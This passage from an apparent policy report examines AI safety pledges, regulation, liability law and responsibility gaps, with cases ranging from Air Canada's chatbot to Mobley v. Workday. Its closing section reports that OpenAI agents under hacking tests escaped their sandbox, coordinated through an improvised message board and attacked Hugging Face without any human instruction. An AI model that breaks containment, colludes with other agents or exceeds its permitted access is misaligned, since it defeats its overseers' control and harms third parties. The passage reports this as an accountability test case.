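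The 2026 accord could gain legal force in the same way, though consumer law punishes lying about a promise more reliably than breaking one. If a signatory announces in January that it has hired an outside auditor when it hasn't, it has made a false statement about safety to its customers. If it instead admits that it missed the deadline, it has broken its commitment, but a deception claim is much harder to make.

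The FTC has started to examine what developers tell the public. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that obtained the accord's deadlines, so the companies have made their promises partly to an official whose agency can prosecute deceptive promises.

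State attorneys general can use similar state laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). California's suit over the July 2026 break-in also relies partly on consumer law and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

### When the misled person is an investor

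Securities law forbids false or misleading statements that a reasonable investor would consider important. The SEC has used it against "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to help choose investments.

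In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed its product removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

These cases all concern what a product could do, which the SEC could check. General promises of good conduct are much harder to enforce. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its standards of business conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that HP had misled them by advertising high ethical standards. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered a code of conduct "inherently aspirational".

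An AI principle such as "we put safety first" would probably get the same treatment, while "an outside laboratory tested this model before release" is a factual claim that can be false. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, so they now make many more of their statements to public investors. Those investors could recover losses if a false safety claim inflated the share price, but a patient or job applicant harmed by the product would get nothing from such a case.

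### The EU's voluntary code

In the European Union, the law came first. The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Suppliers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

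The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains in detail how a company can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show compliance with the Act, while one that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

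The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

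The code also includes a safety framework, but the company gives it to the Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only if dealing with the risk requires it. EU officials may therefore know more about a company's safety plans than Californian officials do, while the public knows less. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office if they think the supplier has broken the rules.

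The code is as voluntary as the White House and Seoul texts, but it has more force because a signatory that leaves it is still bound by the Act.

### Promises in contracts

In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors won rules on AI through their unions' contracts with the studios. Under the writers' contract, a studio can't require a writer to use AI or treat AI output as source material that reduces the writer's credit. It must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Under the actors' contract, a studio must get a performer's consent and pay them before using a digital replica of them.

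If a studio breaks these terms, the unions can take it to arbitration, and a studio can't change the terms alone. The unions got this power by striking for months, which job applicants and patients cannot do. The contracts also ran only until mid-2026, so the unions had to bargain again for any protection they wanted to keep.

Customers have some of the same power when they buy software. A hospital could require the vendor of its X-ray software to guarantee a maximum error rate for children, with a refund if the software does worse. The vendor's accuracy claim would then be a contract term, and the hospital could sue if the vendor broke it. Patients would benefit from the contract, though they would not be parties to it.

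Governments can also bargain with companies. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the agreement OpenAI signed with California on 27 October 2025. Together the two states obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

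The most unusual condition bars OpenAI's directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" when they decide on safety and security, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company can also halt a release. OpenAI can't remove these conditions without dealing with the states, whereas Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new policy.

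Critics doubt that the conditions will work. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes unanswered questions about what will keep the non-profit independent. Proving why a director voted for a release would also be difficult, since the director could give a safety reason for a decision made for profit.

### How courts use industry codes

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Courts decide what was reasonable, and they can consider an industry's own rules as evidence.

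In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football. The hospital's doctor put on a cast that was too tight, staff did not respond adequately to the signs of damage, and the patient lost the leg. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider the hospital's own bylaws and national accreditation standards. The standards belonged to a voluntary scheme, an earlier form of the Joint Commission's programme. They were not conclusive, but they helped the jury judge what the hospital could have done and what it should have known.

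An industry can't protect itself from liability by having low standards. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tugs carried proper radios at the time, but a US appeals court held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

By the same reasoning, a person harmed by an AI model could point out that a dozen developers have published safety frameworks and that the defendant did less than its rivals. This argument could affect companies that never signed a pledge. But a developer's strict internal rules could also be used as evidence against it if it broke them, so its lawyers may prefer vague ones. Some US courts exclude a company's internal policies from evidence to avoid discouraging strict rules.

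### A binding law that changed little

If pledges are weak because nobody can enforce them, a binding law should work much better. New York City has such a law for hiring. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

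In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators look at the websites of 391 employers, much as an applicant would. The students found bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool that ranks candidates can fall outside the law if recruiters give its score no more weight than other factors. The employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one that the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The zeros in the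 scoring of the White House commitments are ambiguous in a similar way, because they could mean either that a company failed to meet a commitment or that it disclosed nothing about it.

The city's enforcement agency had the legal power to find out, but used it poorly. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency did little to look for violations on its own. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

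Waiting for complaints was an especially bad strategy here, because applicants who receive no notice often don't know they have anything to complain about.

Even full compliance would have left much harm in place. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age or disability, so they would not have tested the age discrimination claim that thousands of people have joined against Workday. The law also sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the published figures might help someone sue under other laws.

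The law produced 18 published audits, probably more than applicants would have had without it. Its failure shows that a duty needs a clear scope and an inspector who checks compliance. Under SB 53, most large developers are easy to identify, so they can't quietly decide they are exempt the way New York's employers can. But no inspector routinely checks their work.

### The argument for starting with voluntary measures

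Supporters of voluntary measures seldom claim that companies should regulate themselves forever. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can act.
2. Developers know more than officials about which safeguards work.
3. Nobody knows the best safeguards yet, so companies should try several before a law fixes one.
4. Lawmakers will later turn the successful practices into duties.

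There is good evidence that voluntary commitments can be agreed faster than laws can be passed. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to enactment, and its predecessor had failed the year before. Six companies agreed on the 2026 accord over lunch, though its deadlines took another two months.

The premise about expertise is also plausible. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators have limited knowledge, but they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They therefore recommend that lawmakers start by requiring companies to follow broad principles, such as keeping a system safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies do so. More detailed rules would follow as officials learn. If they are right, developers'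 expertise justifies a flexible law rather than no law.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to be enough.

New York's experience supports the premise about learning. The city wrote a detailed rule early, and it now has an audit that measures too little and a definition that is easy to avoid. SB 53 followed a more successful sequence, in which the legislature made safety frameworks compulsory after the major developers had, according to the bill's preamble, already made them standard practice. The preamble adds that some developers' reports were not consistent or sufficient. If companies don't publish comparable results, they can try many approaches without anyone learning much.

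Everything then depends on the last premise, that law will follow.

### The argument that they delay law

Critics think voluntary measures make the last premise less likely to come true. They argue that pledges delay legislation, because a pledge makes a problem look as if someone is dealing with it and companies then offer the pledge as a substitute for law.

There is good evidence that companies offer pledges as substitutes for regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom to oppose separate state requirements, and suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning in the letter that small companies could not absorb the costs of regulation as large ones can. The 2026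 accord was part of what WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) calls a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

It is much harder to show that law would have come sooner, and the federal bills of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan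 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The accord came about two weeks after that report. By early December, Congress had passed neither bill.

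The timing fits the critics' account, since a president who has just announced a deal with the industry has less need of a law. Their best argument, though, is that the pledge may have limited how much the legislature asked for, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves. The independent audits, which went further, were dropped before the final vote.

Defenders can reply that the House draft ran into trouble in June, almost four months before the accord existed, and that the trouble was over state laws, not a belief that pledges were enough. Congress might have passed nothing in these years even without pledges, which would have left the public with neither a law nor pledges. They can also point out that California's broader bill was vetoed, while the one built on existing practice became law.

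Some of the companies now ask for regulation. OpenAI supported California's auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. This weakens the claim that the industry only wants to delay regulation, though established companies may also benefit from it. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could form a "moat" against smaller competitors but might still be necessary.

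The critics seem right that a pledge with no end date is a poor way to prepare for a law. The White House commitments of 2023 were to last until regulation arrived, and Canada's code has outlasted the bill it was meant to precede. The EU avoided this problem because its Act already set dates for duties and fines when companies signed the code. Signing could not postpone the law, though companies could still influence the details.

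## Where responsibility for harm is left unclear

California's frontier AI law lets the state seek a fine from a developer but provides no compensation for the people its model harms. To be compensated, they need a party who ought to pay, a law that requires that party to pay, and enough evidence to prove the case. Any of the three can be missing, and writers on AI tend to call the problem a "responsibility gap" whichever one it is.

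The hospital software that puts children's fractures too low in the queue could leave a girl waiting nine hours for a radiologist to look at her X-ray, and her broken elbow could heal badly. Her family could then have nobody to hold to account, for any of four reasons.

| Gap | How it could happen in this case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is to blame | The vendor and the hospital both tested the software carefully on children, and neither could have foreseen this error | Insurance or a fund that pays without fault |
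| Too many people share the blame | An engineer left children out of the tests, a manager approved them, the hospital didn't ask and the radiologist trusted the ranking | Duties assigned to named people in advance |
| The law gives no remedy | The vendor was careless, but a legal rule bars the family's claim | A change in the law |
| The evidence is out of reach | The vendor was careless and the law allows a claim, but only the vendor can see its test results | Access to the records, or a rule that makes the vendor prove its case |

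The family could face more than one of these gaps. Software that explained its rankings might help them prove carelessness, but it wouldn't help if the law barred the claim.

### Matthias's argument that nobody is to blame

The philosophical debate dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. The argument can be set out in six steps:

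1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual shows who has control. The operator answers for harm if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, in ways its manufacturer can't predict.
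4. Operators often can't step in, because the machine works too fast or has better information than they do.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
6. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that traditional ideas of responsibility leave a gap. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from its users' movements. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will be short on average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

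Step 3 fits the lift better than it fits much of the AI now in use. Most AI medical devices run fixed algorithms, as Rost notes, so a vendor can test the version it sells. The vendor may not know why its software misranks a particular X-ray, but it can measure how often the software misranks children's X-rays.

Another of Matthias's examples seems to count against his argument. He describes software for diagnosing lung cancer whose programmers deliberately made false alarms more likely than missed cancers. That choice was sensible, but the programmers could still be asked to defend it. Matthias also concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it may matter most to someone seeking compensation.

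### Four kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one kind of gap, the culpability gap, and they add three more.

| Kind of responsibility | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
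| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | A doctor can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to citizens | Private contractors can't or won't explain mistakes in a US state's welfare software |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the will and ability to act on it | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effect on people's well-being is not her concern |

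Some of these gaps can arise even with quite simple software that does not learn. When a welfare office automates its decisions, much of the discretion moves from case workers, whom citizens can question, to programmers and data analysts they never meet. A gap in active responsibility can also arise before any harm occurs, for example if nobody at the X-ray vendor thinks it is their job to consider children.

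Some philosophers answer that blameless accidents are nothing new. Simpson and Müller point out that a bridge can collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this if the risk is low and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while the standards for AI are themselves in dispute. This reply is good for now, but it will weaken as courts and regulators settle what careful developers should do.

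### Why some philosophers deny the gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not control or predict what it did, but she is clearly to blame because she was careless. Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice. People who believe in responsibility gaps therefore need to find cases in which someone took due care and escapes blame only because the machine was autonomous. Königs thinks they haven't specified when this happens.

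Königs also doubts that such gaps would do much harm. If they arise only when people have been careful, they give nobody an excuse to be careless. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they don't deserve blame.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap ought by definition to bother people. That is largely a dispute about words. Königs's argument about incentives faces a more practical difficulty, because it works only if outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones. A careless vendor that keeps the evidence to itself can present its product's failure as an unforeseeable accident.

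*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, challenges Matthias's first step with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He has no control during the seizure, but he knowingly took the risk of driving. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a person who chooses to travel in a self-driving car, and calls the user "the most obvious culprit". The reasoning is less convincing in this case, because the driver knows about his own illness, while a passenger knows little about the car beyond what its manufacturer has disclosed.

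Daniel Tigard denies the gap for another reason, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace his view to the philosopher Peter Strawson, who started from how people actually respond to each other, such as with resentment or gratitude. The more traditional view starts from whether a person had abilities such as control and knowledge, and allows blame only if they did. If responsibility depends on people's practices of responding to each other, society can adjust those practices. It might, for example, expect a company to answer questions about a failure for which nobody deserves punishment.

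But practices of blame can go wrong. As Oimann and Tollon point out, young children wouldn't become responsible for their actions just because most adults started blaming them. Strawson's followers usually add that blame must be fitting, which means they have to explain what makes it fitting. Control and knowledge are obvious candidates, so they face Matthias's problem again.

A few philosophers welcome some responsibility gaps. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that autonomous machines can have the advantage of sparing people responsibility for certain choices. When a hospital is short of radiologists, some patients have to wait, and it might be kinder not to make a doctor choose which ones, although someone still decided how many radiologists to employ.

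### Many hands

The problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses, goes back to a 1980 article on government officials by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

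The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the designers had fitted no warning light for the captain. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the case to distinguish the problem of "many hands" from cases where nobody is to blame. Several people were at fault, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed.

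The criminal case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990. Under English law at the time, a company was guilty of manslaughter only if a senior manager was personally guilty, and prosecutors couldn't add together several people's smaller failings. A company could therefore escape conviction when responsibility for a death was spread across many people. Parliament closed this gap in 2007 by creating an offence based on how an organisation's senior managers run its activities.

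Compensation is often easier to get than a conviction in such cases. In many legal systems, if several companies wrongfully cause the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then argue among themselves about who pays what. The girl with the broken elbow would need to show that the vendor was partly responsible, but not whether its share was 60% or 70%.

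### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall too easily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, absorbs the blame in a way that protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* gives three of Elish's examples: the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the control panel had misled them.

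In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona. Its safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators criticised both her and Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the safety staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A person in a moral crumple zone may therefore deserve only part of the blame.

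The common promise that a human will make the final decision can leave that person blamed for errors they had little chance of catching. A radiologist with thirty seconds per image and no information about the software's weaknesses can hardly catch its errors, but her signature makes her easy to blame. Before accepting such a promise as a safeguard, a buyer could check whether the person has enough time, information and authority to overrule the software. AIhub adds that people in this position correct many of a system's mistakes before those mistakes do harm, and the AI gets the credit for being reliable.

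### Whom companies themselves hold accountable

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their main business. Their jobs ranged from data analysis and cybersecurity to marketing. Three of them saw the AI provider as accountable for the system, regardless of who had supplied its data or built its parts. Others thought responsibility was blurred because so many companies contribute to one product.

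Ten of the 15 said that lines of responsibility needed to be clearer, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith". Even a visit to a supplier's premises couldn't fully reassure them. Inside their own companies, some departments wanted another department to take charge of AI compliance, partly because of the paperwork. People in non-technical jobs tended to see the supplier or the compliance team as accountable.

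The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the numbers don't show how common these views are. But the views fit the hiring case, where the vendor and the employer can each blame the other.

### The harm moves along the chain

A court often starts with whoever dealt directly with the victim. In the United States, the girl's family would probably sue the radiologist and the hospital for medical negligence. The hospital might then try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. The family could also sue the vendor directly, but its chances might depend on how the software reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Such claims usually remain possible for devices that took an easier route,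 as most AI devices do, so a patient can have fewer rights against a manufacturer whose device went through a stricter review.

### A company answers for its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after a trip, as another page on its website explained, and it refused to refund the difference.

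Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

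The case is over, and the airline said it would comply. Other courts don't have to follow this small-claims decision, but its reasoning is simple and would apply to most companies that use a chatbot to talk to customers. It gives little guidance on developers' responsibility, because nobody brought the chatbot's supplier into the case.

Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and his loss was the difference between two fares. A job applicant who receives a rejection email has no comparable record or easily measured loss.

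### Does the vendor answer for screening applicants?

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a victim can sue the company that supplied the software instead of the deployer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, a business that finds candidates for employers, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. As Mobley described it, the software took part in deciding which applicants went forward, rather than only applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

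That ruling assumed that Mobley's description was true, but the court has yet to decide whether it was. The March 2027 hearing is about who can sue together. If Workday wins because its customers made the decisions, applicants can still sue employers, but each applicant would have to work out which employers used which features.

The age claim also shows that a legal remedy can depend on where someone lives. Lin allowed disparate-impact claims over age, but federal appeals courts whose territory includes Florida and Illinois had rejected such claims in 2016 and 2019, respectively. An older applicant who brought the same claim in those states under the federal age discrimination statute would lose, even with excellent evidence.

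For many applicants, the evidence is the harder part. Criminal defendants face a similar problem with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending and whose developer keeps its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult it as long as they received written warnings about its limits and it didn't determine the sentence. But Rost explains that even the court couldn't check the method. A defendant who appeals against a sentence may therefore be unable to inspect the score that influenced it.

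### Suits over harm to chatbot users

In the chatbot suits, the user is usually the person harmed, and the developer often supplies the product directly, so there may be no separate deployer. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google, which had links to the company and its technology.

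In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This mattered because US product liability law mainly concerns goods, and it was unclear whether software counted. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

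The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. That argument resembles a moral crumple zone, except that the nearest human was also the victim. It may still have some legal force, because courts can reduce or refuse compensation if a user ignored clear rules. It is much weaker if the company could foresee that distressed teenagers would use the product this way.

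By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general followed Florida in suing the company over its assurances that ChatGPT was safe, particularly for children. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states. The states' cases are at an early stage.

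Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the most direct legal use of Matthias's argument. A company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

### Europe's new product liability rules

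The European Union has moved further towards making producers pay without proof of fault. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software if its developers don't supply it as part of a business. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985.

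The girl's family would have to prove that the X-ray software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The family wouldn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, so the rule is closer to the outcome-linked liability in the vendor model. The vendor may also be liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or learning under its control. If the vendor is outside the EU, the family can usually claim from an importer or another company in the supply chain.

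To address the evidence gap, the directive also lets a court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once the family has made a plausible case. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that its claim is likely to be right. The vendor can try to disprove these presumptions.

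One defence can still leave nobody responsible for some harms. A producer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can restrict this defence. It will probably lead to arguments about AI models whose failures surprise even experts, although a vendor that never tested its software on children would find the defence hard to use.

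The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It could therefore help the family of a chatbot user. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help Mobley or Moffatt.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It was meant to help victims who have to prove fault, including those harmed by deployers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

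| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have to pay | Mainly producers, sometimes importers or sellers | Anyone at fault, including deployers |
| What the victim has to prove | Defect, damage and the link between them | Fault and damage, with some help on the link |
| Which harms | Injury, private property and private data | Any harm covered by national fault-based law, which can include discrimination |
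| Help with evidence | Disclosure by the company being sued | Disclosure about high-risk AI systems, sometimes before a suit |

The proposal would have kept each country's definition of fault. Its main benefit would have been to let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. This would have helped a rejected applicant who could show that an employer had broken a rule on AI but not how the breach had affected her score.

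The loss of the proposal is greater for job applicants than for people who are physically injured. Some industry groups considered it unnecessary alongside the new product rules and the AI Act, and they had a point about physical injuries, where the two directives overlapped. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but the applicant has to find those facts first. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. A court could take the employer's refusal to disclose this into account, but that helps an applicant much less than a right to see how the software scored her would.

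### When an auditor, certifier or award jury was wrong

An assessor usually owes its main duties to the client that pays for the assessment. The people who later suffer harm have no contract with the assessor, and many never knew it existed. Whether they can sue depends on the country, the type of loss and what the assessor told the public.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test implants, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. It left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent. Women with the same implants and the same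 certifier could therefore get different results.

A certifier of AI management systems could make a similar defence. ISO 42001 doesn't require certifiers to measure how often software misranks children's X-rays, so missing those errors may not be negligent. The defence would be weaker if the auditor had seen evidence of the problem and ignored it. Two people interviewed by McCormack and colleagues described financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. The researchers also heard that auditors sometimes discussed findings with the company before writing the official report. If so, there might be no written record of what an auditor knew.

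US courts have sometimes let a consumer sue over a seal of approval. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher because it had encouraged readers to believe it had checked the products, but she had to show she had relied on the seal. A patient rarely knows which certificates a hospital's software has, so could rarely show this, and a rejected applicant has even less chance to rely on one.

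Award juries are probably safer from lawsuits than certifiers, and the usual penalty for a bad award is embarrassment. Calling a product the "best" is mostly an opinion, and judges who say they read only the entrants' applications have not claimed to test anything. An organiser would take a greater risk by announcing that its winners were safe or free of bias.

### Can a victim rely on a pledge to a government?

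Suppose a company signs the 2026 accord but never hires an outside auditor, and criminals then use its model to attack a hospital's computers. A proper audit would have found the weakness they exploited. The hospital would have little basis to sue for breach of the accord, because the company made its promise to the government and the text creates no legal duty to anyone.

Even a real contract with a government often gives outsiders no right to sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the US government that limited the prices they charged certain clinics. A county that ran some of the clinics said the companies had overcharged it. The Supreme Court held that the county couldn't sue to enforce the agreements, although the lower prices were plainly meant to benefit clinics like these.

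The hospital could still sue for negligence and use the pledge as evidence of what a careful developer would do. Many US states also recognise a duty to take reasonable care once someone has begun a service that protects other people. That duty might apply if the company had started monitoring for attacks and the hospital had dropped its own precautions as a result. It is much harder to apply to a promise the company never began to carry out.

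A legislature can avoid these difficulties by giving victims their own right to sue. California did this for companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Since January 2026, their operators have needed a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A person injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

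## A test case: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. By then OpenAI had signed several pledges, outside experts had graded its safety work, investors were financing it and laws covered its conduct. The break-in therefore gives some evidence of what each of these pressures can do.

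### What happened and who was affected

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave each agent a piece of software to attack inside a test environment. The environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other, but they shared discoveries on an improvised message board, went online and attacked Hugging Face over several days around 11 July.

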